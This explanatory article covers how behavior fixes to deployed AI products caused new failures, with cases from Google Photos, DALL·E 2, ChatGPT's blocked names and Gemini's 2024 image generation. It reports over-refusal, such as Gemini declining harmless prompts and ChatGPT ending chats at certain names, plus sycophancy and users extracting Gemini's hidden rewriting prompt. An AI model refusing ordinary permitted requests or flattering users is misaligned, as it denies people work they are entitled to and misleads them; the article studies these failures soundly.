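# Fixes to deployed AI behavior that caused new public failures

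## What a behavior fix is and where it acts in a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is a program that answers typed requests in ordinary language, and many also make pictures or write software. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each is built on a language model, a very large set of numerical weights that a company adjusts through training until the model produces useful text. Companies keep changing these products after release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists the company's safety documents, has two entries for October 2026 updates to a single model, GPT-6 Luna.

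Many such changes are behavior fixes, which a company makes to correct or prevent a known fault in how the product responds, such as flattery or an offensive picture. A narrow fix targets one fault, and the company tests it mainly on that fault. It may work as intended on that fault and still damage something else. If the product did something acceptably before a change and does it worse afterwards, the loss is a regression. An overcorrection is a regression in which the fix applies its remedy where none was needed. For example, a company trains a chatbot to refuse requests about killing, and the chatbot then declines to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Developers call this kind of overcorrection over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

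The documented public cases run from photo labels in 2015 to ChatGPT updates in late 2026. They differ in where the company made the change, which largely determines how fast a fix takes effect, how widely it applies and how hard it is to reverse.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chat app for a Van Gogh-style oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. The path described here combines parts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each documented. A product may lack some of these parts or run them in a different order.

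Settings act first, because they determine which model answers and how long it reasons. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's published report on the model's safety tests and their results, describes a router that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The choice depends on factors such as the request's complexity and whether the user has typed "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router continuously on live signals, including when users switch models by hand, so the routing can change between announced releases.

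Reasoning time works similarly. Anthropic explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that its programming assistant sends an effort value with each request. More effort generally gives better output, but users wait longer and use up their allowance faster. A company can change the default effort in one release and restore it in the next. The change affects nearly all users because few adjust the default. Even after Anthropic added startup notices and an on-screen selector, most users kept it.

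The app then places the system prompt in front of the user's words. This is a set of standing instructions from the operator, which the user usually never sees. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps send one at the start of every conversation, partly to supply current facts and partly to encourage certain habits, such as discussing topics objectively. An edit to it involves no training and can go live within hours. When OpenAI wanted to contain the GPT-4o update of April 2025, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. Returning users to the earlier model, which it began on the Monday, took around 24 hours, by the account in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.)

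A system prompt affects only the app that sends it. Anthropic's prompt updates, for example, do not apply to its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. An app may also use more than one prompt. For current models, Anthropic publishes a single version, which covers some chats with web search turned off. The other chats use unpublished versions, so an outsider often cannot tell which instructions a given conversation started with. Developers can undo an edit by restoring the old text. OpenAI judges that system prompts have a more limited effect on outputs than post-training changes do, but that is a tendency at best, and the Grok and Claude Code cases both involve edited system prompts.

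If the user wants a picture, the request may next go through prompt rewriting, the automatic editing of a user's request before it reaches the model that answers it. Google's cloud service for its Imagen picture models uses a language model to do this. In the example in Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the user's two short sentences ask for a raccoon in formal clothes and a hat, and name a painter. The language model expands them into a long paragraph, adding details such as a tailored tuxedo, a crisp white shirt, a bow tie and a background that swirls in blue, yellow and green.

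A company that dislikes how its pictures turn out can change the rewriter's instructions without changing the picture model. The change then applies to every request the rewriter handles, including those that were already fine. In Google's service, the rewriter is on by default for four model versions, and a developer can turn it off with one true-or-false setting. The rewritten text is harder to inspect because Google Cloud returns it only when the original has fewer than 30 words.

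Once the request reaches the model, a fix means training. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has already had an initial round of training on large collections of text. It fine-tunes that model on example answers from people or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training process adjusts the weights so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, each with its own weighting, to score things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. All training after the initial round is called post-training.

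A company can change the training data by filtering material out or adding examples of the behavior it wants. It can also change the reward signals by adding a new one or changing how much each one counts. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

Training is the slow way to fix a chatbot's behavior. Strictly speaking, removing something from the initial training data requires training a new base model. Post-training takes less work, but it still produces a new version that the company has to evaluate and roll out. The new version can change behavior in several products at once, but it doesn't always reach all of them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a change to the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026, that applied to both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) says that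 when the company put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT in August 2026, its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product kept the July versions under the same names.

A trained change is also awkward to reverse, because there is no line of text to delete. Developers usually roll back to the version before the change, which removes any other improvements made in the withdrawn version. Training can also affect behavior beyond its target in ways that are hard to foresee. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay about its published rules for model behavior, OpenAI concedes that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently from what its developers wanted in situations that training did not include.

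Filters can check both what goes into a model and what comes out. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three checks in OpenAI's picture generator for ChatGPT. First, a language model compares the request with company policy and blocks it if it violates that policy. A separate monitoring model then examines the text and images going into the generator, and later examines the finished picture before the user sees it. A company can tighten or loosen a filter's threshold, or add a blocked term, almost at once, but retraining the monitor takes longer. A filter applies to all the traffic that passes through it but does not change the model's own tendencies. Sometimes a company wants to restrict what users see without changing the model. When OpenAI's tests found that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol performed worse than its predecessor on disallowed sexual content, the company added a safeguard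 outside the model to keep graphic erotic material from users.

### How companies test a change

An offline evaluation is a fixed set of test tasks that a company runs on a model before release. It can find only the kinds of fault its designers thought to test for. An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old, and compares the results. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use, all of which depend on what users notice and how they react.

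The two methods can give different results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it replaced, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during its online experiments. OpenAI released the model and committed to investigating the discrepancy.

Ablation means removing one component to measure its effect. Anthropic does this with Claude Code's system prompt, removing lines to learn what each contributes. The company has also committed to gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that might make the product less intelligent. During a soak period, a change runs for a while before the company rolls it out further.

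System-level review is broader than any of these methods. It means testing the whole product before full release, with all changes combined, on behavior outside the fix's target. This is needed because OpenAI often tests many small adjustments independently, then combines them into one model, which it evaluates for launch. The product also includes parts outside that model, such as memory, custom instructions and monitoring, and OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec describes only the model.

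Published safety tests tend to cover only part of a deployed chatbot. For the August 2026 models, OpenAI ran its disallowed-content tests without the system-level safeguards, and generally ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings. Both choices are reasonable, since leaving the safeguards off exposes the model's own behavior and the lowest settings account for the vast majority of use. But tests without the safeguards cannot reveal a bad interaction between the model and a filter.

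The test of ChatGPT Images 2.5 covered the full chain of checks. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and with one of the two new models, 1.09% of them led to an unsafe picture that the checks would have let through. Because OpenAI used only prompts meant to produce violations, the test could not detect filters blocking harmless pictures by mistake.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for something closer to a system-level review of changes to AI-enabled medical devices. In its guidance, it recommends that a manufacturer's plan for future modifications describe the changes, explain how they will be developed and validated, and assess their impact.

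### Why a successful fix can make the product worse

A fix can repair most of the faults it targets and still increase the total number of bad responses. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, and 20,000 of its responses have a fault. The company ships a fix that repairs 18,000 of them but spoils 2% of the 980,000 responses that were fine, which comes to 19,600. The chatbot now gives 2,000 responses with the old fault and 19,600 with a new one, so the total rises from 20,000 to 21,600.

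If the company draws its test set only from the faulty class, the test will show a 90% success rate. That figure is correct, but it doesn't cover the other 980,000 requests.

A fix reduces the number of bad responses only if *r* × *f* is greater than *s* × (1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of requests that show the fault, *r* is the share of those that the fix repairs, and *s* is the share of good responses that it spoils. With the numbers above, the fix does harm on balance once it spoils more than about 1.84% of good responses. This limit is lower for rarer faults. If one request in a thousand shows the fault and the repair rate is still 90%, the limit is about 0.09%.

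The overall failure rate would be a poor way to catch this because it rises only from 2.00% to 2.16%. To detect that difference reliably, a company would need to grade roughly 125,000 responses from each version, by a standard calculation with 80% power and a 5% significance level. Testing the new version on requests that the old version handled well would work far better, since it would fail on about ten in a sample of 500.

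The example counts every bad response equally, which real companies have no reason to do. If the old fault was dangerous medical advice and the new one is an occasional needless refusal, 1,600 extra failures may be a good tradeoff. But a company that tested only the faulty class does not know it has made this tradeoff.

### Five questions for each case

The same questions apply to every case:

1. What fault did the company aim at?
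2. Where in the product did it make the change?
3. What did it test beforehand?
4. What new failure appeared?
5. How strong is the evidence that the change caused the failure?

The word "fix" suits some of the cases better than others. Some changes corrected a fault that users or journalists had reported. Others tried to prevent a fault that developers knew from earlier systems. A third group consisted of general improvements not prompted by any single complaint, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 belongs mostly in this group. The categories can overlap. The style change to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 was a general improvement, but OpenAI also promised fewer overlong and bullet-heavy responses, which looks like a fix for a known annoyance.

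The fifth question is usually the hardest to answer from outside. A failure that appears soon after a change may have another cause, particularly when a company ships several changes within weeks. If a rollback stops the failure, the withdrawn version is implicated, but not any specific adjustment in it. An ablation can isolate one component, but the public learns the result only if the company publishes it. Much of the evidence therefore comes from companies' own accounts. These are somewhat credible because the companies are admitting fault against their own interest, but they rely on internal data that nobody else can check.

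## Early fixes that deleted or blocked something, 2015 to 2024

Often the fastest way to stop a product from producing something offensive is to remove whatever produces it. Developers can delete a label, drop pictures from the training data or forbid a name. They don't have to find out why the fault occurred, and they can easily check whether the fix worked. But the fix also affects people who had an ordinary use for what was removed. Google used this kind of fix in 2015, and OpenAI did in 2022 and again by 2024. Only OpenAI's 2022 fix has a published measurement of its side effects.

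### Google Photos and the word "gorilla"

Google launched its Photos app in May 2015. The app recognized what was in users' pictures and sorted them into labeled groups. On June 28, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, was scrolling through his collection. The app had correctly identified his brother's graduation, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). It had also put pictures of him and a friend, both Black, under "gorillas". He complained to Google on Twitter.

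Within days Google apologized and promised "immediate action to prevent this type of result from appearing", according to The Express Tribune's *Google apologises after photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'* (2015). The immediate action was to stop applying the gorilla label to anything. Yonatan Zunger, who led the design of Google's social products, also promised longer-term work on words that need care in photos of people and on recognizing dark-skinned faces. Zunger said the app had previously labeled people of all races as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). The gorilla label was intolerable in a way the earlier error was not, because it has a history as a racist insult.

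Google blamed the mistake on having too few photos of Black people in its training data. If that was right, the direct remedy was to add such photos and retrain the software. The block looked like a stopgap.

In January 2018, Wired magazine published a test of Google Photos in which it searched 40,000 images containing animals by word, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2018), a public collection of press coverage of AI failures. The app recognized many other animals, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. Some other primate words still worked. According to DIY Photography's *There, I fixed it*, a Google spokesperson confirmed to Wired that the company had censored "gorilla" since 2015 and was also blocking the other three words, so the empty results did not just reflect poor recognition of apes.

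The New York Times repeated the test in 2023 with a much smaller set of 44 images showing people, animals and objects. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that searches for cats and kangaroos worked, but searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys found nothing, although some of the photos showed primates. Forty-four images are far too few to measure the software's accuracy, but a small test can still reveal a complete block.

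Apple's photo app had nearly the same gap. It returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, for example on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple may also have disabled the label on purpose, but that is a guess because the company declined to comment.

A Google spokesman said the company kept the app from labeling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". That policy is broader than the four words Google had confirmed blocking in 2018, so the stopgap had apparently expanded during its eight years in place.

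Google's judgment is defensible. Google later said that nearly half a billion people use search in Photos every month, but probably few are looking for apes. Someone who can't find a zoo picture by typing "gorilla" can scroll for it, whereas repeating the 2015 error even once would seriously insult the person in the photo. The benefit and the harm also fall on different people, which makes it hard to justify restoring the label for convenience.

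Blocking the label also prevents anyone outside Google from telling whether the software would still confuse Black people with gorillas. The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, wrote that Google had only "patched over the problem". The test results fit that description, but they would fit equally well if recognition had improved enormously and Google didn't want to risk another mistake. The results may also be out of date, since Google announced in May 2024 that it was adding its Gemini models to photo search (Selier, 2024, *Ask Photos*).

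### DALL·E 2's filtered training data

DALL·E 2, which OpenAI first previewed in April 2022, makes pictures from written descriptions. The hundreds of millions of captioned images collected from the internet to train it included some that were violent or pornographic. A model trained on all of them could produce graphic pictures on request, and might occasionally do so in response to an innocent prompt, so OpenAI removed the violent and pornographic images before training. In a 2022 post, OpenAI described this filter and an effect it had not expected.

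To build the filter, OpenAI defined the categories it wanted to exclude and gathered a few hundred examples of images that did and did not belong in each. It used them to train a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. People then labeled images the classifier had trouble sorting, and OpenAI retrained it on their labels. The company ran the classifier over the whole dataset on a strict setting, accepting the loss of many harmless images to catch nearly all the bad ones. OpenAI reasoned that teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget something. The filter removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the discarded images did not belong in the excluded categories.

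OpenAI tested the filter by training two versions of GLIDE, a predecessor of DALL·E 2, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered one. Any consistent difference between the two models therefore had to come from the missing images. The filtered model generally produced less explicit material when prompted for it, as intended.

The two models also differed on prompts unrelated to sex or violence. Both drew more men than women for "a ceo", but the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. For "military protest", the filtered model almost never showed guns, according to a caption from OpenAI's post that Bouchard quotes.

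OpenAI suggested two possible reasons why the model drew women less often after the filtering. The original dataset may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, even if it contained about as many women as men overall. The classifier may also have flagged harmless pictures of women more readily than harmless pictures of men. Either one would cause the filter to discard a larger share of the pictures of women. Because an image model tends to reproduce the mix of pictures it was trained on, it would then draw fewer women, even for prompts unrelated to what the filter targeted. OpenAI did not work out how much each reason contributed.

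The filter examined only images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI checked whether the dataset had shifted by counting words in the captions before and after filtering. The count took a few minutes. Captions containing "woman" had fallen by 14% and captions containing "man" by 6%, making "woman" about 8.5% rarer relative to "man". That seems small compared with the near-disappearance of female chief executives, but an average over all captions may hide much larger losses in particular kinds of picture. The size of the effect on "a ceo" results is uncertain because OpenAI gave no counts for them.

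#### How reweighting countered the effect

OpenAI's remedy was to make some of the surviving images count for more during training. Its post gives the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, the remaining dataset is one-third dogs and two-thirds cats, and a model trained on it will draw too many cats. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. Doubling the loss for every dog picture makes training proceed as though each dog appeared twice, which restores the balance to half and half.

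For the real dataset, nobody could list every category that the filter had disturbed, so OpenAI calculated the weights automatically:

1. It drew equal numbers of images from the original dataset and the filtered one.
2. It trained a second classifier to estimate which of the two datasets an image came from.
3. It divided the estimated probability that the image came from the original dataset by the probability that it came from the filtered one, and used the result as the image's weight.

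For example, if the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the original dataset, the image's weight is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. Images of that kind are four times as common in the original data as in the filtered data, so each one left after filtering counts as four. The same method gives the dogs a weight of 1.5 and the cats a weight of 0.75, which is the two-to-one ratio needed.

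The second classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work. Every image in the filtered dataset has passed the filter, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognize broad categories of picture but could not predict with certainty whether the filter would remove a particular image.

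With the new weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in captions came within about 1% of their original levels. OpenAI also trained the filtered model further using the weights, and its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had exposed the problem. The company acknowledged that caption counts are only a stand-in for bias in the pictures.

Reweighting made the remaining pictures of women count for more but did not bring back the discarded ones. It also aimed only to restore the balance of the original dataset, and a model trained on that dataset already produced mostly male chief executives. OpenAI later addressed that bias separately by adding text to users' prompts.

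For its next picture generator, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The changes gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the model's bias against producing pictures of women.

OpenAI tested another removal from DALL·E 2's training data in the same way. Earlier models had sometimes reproduced training images exactly, mostly simple graphics that appeared many times in the dataset with small variations. The company removed near-duplicates, which cut almost a quarter of the dataset. It worried that this might harm the model, since pictures of the same clock showing different times could help a model learn to tell those times apart. It trained one model with the duplicates and one without, and human judges slightly preferred the second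 model's pictures. When OpenAI searched again for copied images, using 50,000 prompts from the training data, it found none.

The larger removal did no harm that the judges could detect, while the smaller one skewed the pictures, so the amount of data a company removes is a poor guide to the side effects. They depend more on whether the removal unevenly affects something users care about, and a company has to check for that separately.

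OpenAI found the side effect itself by comparing two small models and counting words, without waiting for users to complain about missing women. A press report in the AI Incident Database called the effect a form of "erasure" and credited OpenAI's researchers with the discovery. The same method would have been harder to apply to Google's block, because that loss was deliberate and a comparison would only have confirmed it.

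### Names that stopped ChatGPT

On November 26, 2024, a Reddit user asked why ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". By the following weekend, many people were trying to make it do so. Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that the app displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, so users had to open a new one. Putting the name anywhere in a prompt had the same effect.

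Other names caused the same error. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* identified the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and Jonathan Turley of George Washington University. Journalists and users also found that the error occurred with the names David Faber, Brian Hood (an Australian mayor) and Guido Scorza (a board member of Italy's data protection authority).

On December 3, OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer and kept it out of responses, according to ZME Science. OpenAI also told TechCrunch, in a statement quoted by Mind Matters, that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It removed the block on Mayer's name, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that Faber, Hood, Turley and Zittrain still triggered the error. OpenAI had called only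 the Mayer block a mistake, which suggests that it had blocked the others on purpose.

The error indicates that the tool matched text rather than identifying people. Many users suspected a connection with David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild" at length but broke off at the exact words "David Mayer". A text match cannot distinguish one David Mayer from another, so the block affected everyone with that name, including a historian. It also affected anyone who mentioned a blocked name in passing.

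Brian Hood's case is the clearest clue to why the blocks were added. In 2023 ChatGPT claimed that he had been found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, a company linked to the country's central bank. His lawyers said that he had worked there, had reported the bribes to the authorities, and was never charged. They were preparing a defamation claim against OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). Language models sometimes invent facts about real people, and it is difficult to train them not to. Blocking Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation, but also from telling anyone that he was the whistleblower.

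It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI blocked his name because of the complaint, but the company did not confirm this. Complaints of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but ChatGPT could write his name normally in a test described in a press report kept in the AI Incident Database. The same report considered whether the error affected people cited in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The lawsuit cites both law professors' work, but other authors cited there did not trigger the error.

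TechCrunch suggested that each of the affected people might have asked for limits on information about them online, though it had no record of any such requests. Zittrain has spoken extensively about the "right to be forgotten", the idea that people should be able to have some personal information removed from search results, and Scorza works for a privacy regulator. The suggestion also fits OpenAI's mention of privacy. But de Rothschild told The Guardian that he had never asked for his name to be removed and had had no contact with ChatGPT.

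OpenAI confirmed that a tool had suppressed "David Mayer", and the error stopped once the company corrected it, so the evidence for the mechanism is strong. The evidence for the motive is weak because OpenAI did not say why that name or the others were on the list, or whether anyone had checked how many people shared a name before blocking it. Users noticed the fault within days because it ended their chats with an error message. The Google Photos block was harder to notice because a search for gorillas returned no results, as it would for someone who had never photographed one.

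## Gemini's images of people, February 2024

A request for a picture of a doctor doesn't specify the doctor's sex or race, so the image generator has to fill them in. Generators in the early 2020s kept drawing the same kinds of people. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu et al., 2024) reviews studies in which generators drew doctors as men and nurses as women, "attractive" people as white and "poor" people as people of color. Since many doctors are men, this fault is visible only across many requests.

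Prompt rewriting can counter demographic bias in generated images without retraining the model. OpenAI did this in 2022 for DALL·E 2, whose training-data filter had at first made women even rarer in its images. Google apparently did the same with Gemini in February 2024. Within about three weeks, the company had to stop the chatbot from generating pictures of people because it was producing images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-style uniforms.

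### Words that OpenAI added to prompts

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population. It applied the technique to any prompt, such as "firefighter", that described a person without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The figure measures only the improvement OpenAI was aiming for. OpenAI did not publish the two rates behind the figure or explain how the technique worked.

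Users worked out from the pictures that words were being added to their prompts. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that Andy Baio, a Twitter user, tried the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" on the day of the announcement. Any word added to the end of that prompt would become the text of the sign. DALL·E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian".

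Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got similar results, according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022). He asked for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a text sign "that says", and DALL·E 2 drew a man above the caption "BLACK MALE". The caption was good evidence that words had been added to his prompt, because picture generators then rarely produced readable words that were not in the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson later confirmed to New Scientist that the company added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts about people, with weights based on the world's population.

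Offert and Phan objected that OpenAI had edited users' prompts instead of fixing the model. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the technique "a sticking plaster". They were right that the model's own tendencies had not changed, so the remedy could be only as good as the rule for choosing which prompts to edit. OpenAI's published rule covered prompts that did not specify race or gender. "A Viking" specifies neither, so on that wording DALL·E 2 had the same gap that embarrassed Google 19 months later. OpenAI may have escaped a similar scandal because it edited only some prompts and still restricted access to the product.

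OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts for DALL·E 3. A request for a typical American then usually produced white, Asian and Black people, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024).

### From a request to a picture in Gemini

Google added picture generation to its chatbot a few days before February 8, 2024, when it renamed the chatbot from Bard to Gemini, as SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) reports. Google's statements and users' experiments together suggest that a request took this path:

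1. The user typed a request into the Gemini app.
2. The chatbot turned the request into a description of a picture. Google's instructions told it to mention different ethnicities and genders when the picture included people.
3. Imagen 2, a separate model, drew pictures from that description.
4. The app showed the pictures to the user.

Google confirmed only part of this. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, on February 23. Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had built the feature on Imagen 2 and "tuned" it to avoid several known faults of earlier picture generators, including violent or sexual pictures and pictures of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world. He did not say what the tuning consisted of, and it could have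 been further training, written instructions, or both.

The evidence for written instructions comes from users. About two weeks before the pause, Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, shared a prompt on LinkedIn that made Gemini display the text it used to generate pictures. He observed that the rewritten requests mentioned different ethnicities, according to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*.

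Another user asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. According to Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, Gemini declined to draw them, citing policy restrictions, and offered a written description that would include "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned". The user had mentioned neither. The simplest explanation is that the language model received Google's instructions together with the user's message and did not distinguish between them.

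Neither finding would be conclusive alone, since chatbots sometimes invent instructions when a user asks to see them, and anyone can fake a screenshot. But the two users worked by different methods, and their findings fit the pictures and Google's later admission. Gemini therefore probably rewrote prompts to add demographic terms. It is unknown whether Google's tuning included anything else.

#### A German soldier in 1943

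Suppose a user types "photo of a German soldier 1943". The request involves a person but doesn't mention race or sex, so the rewriting rule applies. The chatbot might write one description of a Black man in a German uniform, another of an Asian woman in the same uniform, and a third of a white man. Imagen 2 then draws each description. These descriptions are invented, but The Decoder reported that this request could return stylized pictures of Black and Asian people in such uniforms.

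Both models did what Google built them to do. Testing Imagen 2 alone would have shown that the pictures matched their descriptions, and testing the prompt rewriting only on requests like "someone walking a dog" would have shown a good range of people.

A company should vary race and sex only when the request doesn't determine them, and the rule lacked this condition. A request can determine them by stating them, as in Raghavan's example of "a Black teacher in a classroom", or by naming a person, group, place or period that implies them, as "German soldier 1943" mostly does.

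The second kind of request is much harder to recognize. A simple program can search a prompt for the word "Black", but recognizing that "signers of the Declaration of Independence" already determines who should be in the picture requires historical knowledge. Often, history only partly determines who should appear. Most sailors in the British navy of 1805 were white, but some were Black, so a picture of a whole crew could accurately include both.

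*Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reproduces a post by a user who complained that asking for more historically accurate pictures made the results less accurate. A rule applied to every request about people would explain why the extra wording didn't help, though one user's experience is weak evidence.

### Google's two admitted failures

Complaints spread quickly on Wednesday, February 21, as users posted Gemini's pictures of America's Founding Fathers as people of color. The next day, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people and promised to release an improved version "soon".

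In his post on February 23, Raghavan described two separate failures. One was that the tuning to show a range of people had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". This was a clear overcorrection, and the evidence for its cause is strong because Google itself blamed its fix. Google did not publish an ablation, so nobody outside the company knows how often the failure happened.

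The other failure was over-refusal. Raghavan wrote that "over time" the model became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. When users asked for "a glamour shot" of a couple and changed only the ethnicity or nationality, Gemini produced pictures of Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but not of a white couple, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. This suggests that the word "white" caused the different result.

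The cause of the refusals is less clear. A model's weights do not change on their own, so Gemini must have become more cautious because Google changed something, either during development or in the three weeks after launch. Raghavan did not identify the change, which may have been unrelated to the instructions to diversify pictures.

Gemini added people of color to pictures where their presence made no sense, and it refused to draw white people when asked. The two failures looked like one policy to users. A former Google engineer wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist, as Morris reported.

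Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before pictures of people returned, but he described no testing from before the launch. Google had said the feature would return "soon." Six months later, on August 28, 2024, it announced that it was restoring the feature with a newer picture model, Imagen 3, at first for paying subscribers writing in English. Google could have rewritten a single badly worded instruction in a day, so the delay suggests either that the repair involved more than that or that Google had become very careful.

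### How much accuracy diversity instructions cost

Wan and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured the same kind of failure in other image generators. They could not include Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating images of people.

The test set contained 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each named a historical event and a group that took part in it. The language model GPT-4o generated the events and groups, then used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders were present and which was most common. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

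The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, an openly available generator, to draw the faces of representative members of each group. They then repeated the requests with two versions of a diversity instruction. In one, they asked for people "from diverse racial groups". In the other, they added that anyone could belong to the group regardless of skin color or race. They used equivalent wording for the gender tests. A program called FairFace then found the faces in each picture and sorted them into seven racial categories or two genders.

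For race, one of their scores is the share of the seven categories that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. Another counts how many more categories appear in the picture than in the historical record, divided by seven. Multiplying that score by seven gives the average number of extra groups per picture. DALL·E 3 had these results for race:

| Added to the request | Categories correctly included or left out | Extra racial groups per picture |
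|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, plus "think step by step" | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| The same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "Irrespective of skin color or race" | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, plus "think step by step" | 62.9% | 1.6 |
| The same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

DALL·E 3's accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points with either diversity instruction. Stable Diffusion's fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one instruction and to 58.6% with the other. Across both instructions, 54.7% of the race cases became more diverse, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all race cases.

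DALL·E 3's pictures were often wrong even without an instruction. FairFace may account for some of those errors, since it can misjudge faces, particularly artificial ones. OpenAI's prompt rewriting may account for others, if it was also adding diversity to the supposedly plain requests. The drop in accuracy is more reliable than the starting level because the researchers used FairFace to sort the faces each time.

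The paper's abstract and introduction describe a "factuality tax", and the introduction reports that diversity instructions increased the divergence from historical diversity by 181.66%. That figure needs care because it averages two very different increases in the paper's DALL·E 3 results, about 57% for race and 307% for gender. The gender increase is large partly because the starting value was only 5.22%. One of DALL·E 3's two gender results with a diversity instruction also matches a Stable Diffusion result to the last digit on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The race results do not have this problem.

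The remedies are the most useful part of the study for understanding Gemini. In one, a language model generated step-by-step reasoning about the request before DALL·E 3 drew it. Wan and colleagues consider this a failure because the reasoning sometimes correctly identified an event's participants as all men and then set out how to change that in the image, as the diversity instruction required. That judgment seems too harsh for race, where this step recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it fits the gender results better.

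The other remedy gave the language model relevant passages from Wikipedia and had it add facts about the participants to the prompt. The pictures were then more accurate than those made with no diversity instruction. The test favored this method somewhat, since the researchers had used the same kind of Wikipedia search to create the correct answers. The result still supports the idea that Gemini's rule lacked a check on historical context. A company can keep an instruction to vary people's appearance and avoid many errors if the system first establishes who was there.

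Every test case was historical, so the experiment measured the harm from diversity instructions where harm was likely, but not their benefit for requests such as "a doctor". Both generators are old by 2026 standards, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones.

### Oversight, politics or a badly specified aim

Google described the episode as an engineering mistake. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, said the company would continue to show a range of people for open-ended prompts but that historical contexts "have more nuance to them". Probably nobody at Google wanted Gemini to depict Nazis as racially diverse. The pictures offended people across the political spectrum, and Google stopped producing them about a day after complaints began to spread widely. OpenAI had also published a rule with the same gap, so the mistake was not unique to Google.

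Still, the error was less obscure than "oversight" implies. Historical scenes are an obvious request for a picture generator, and Gostev had publicly described the added ethnicities about two weeks before Google acted.

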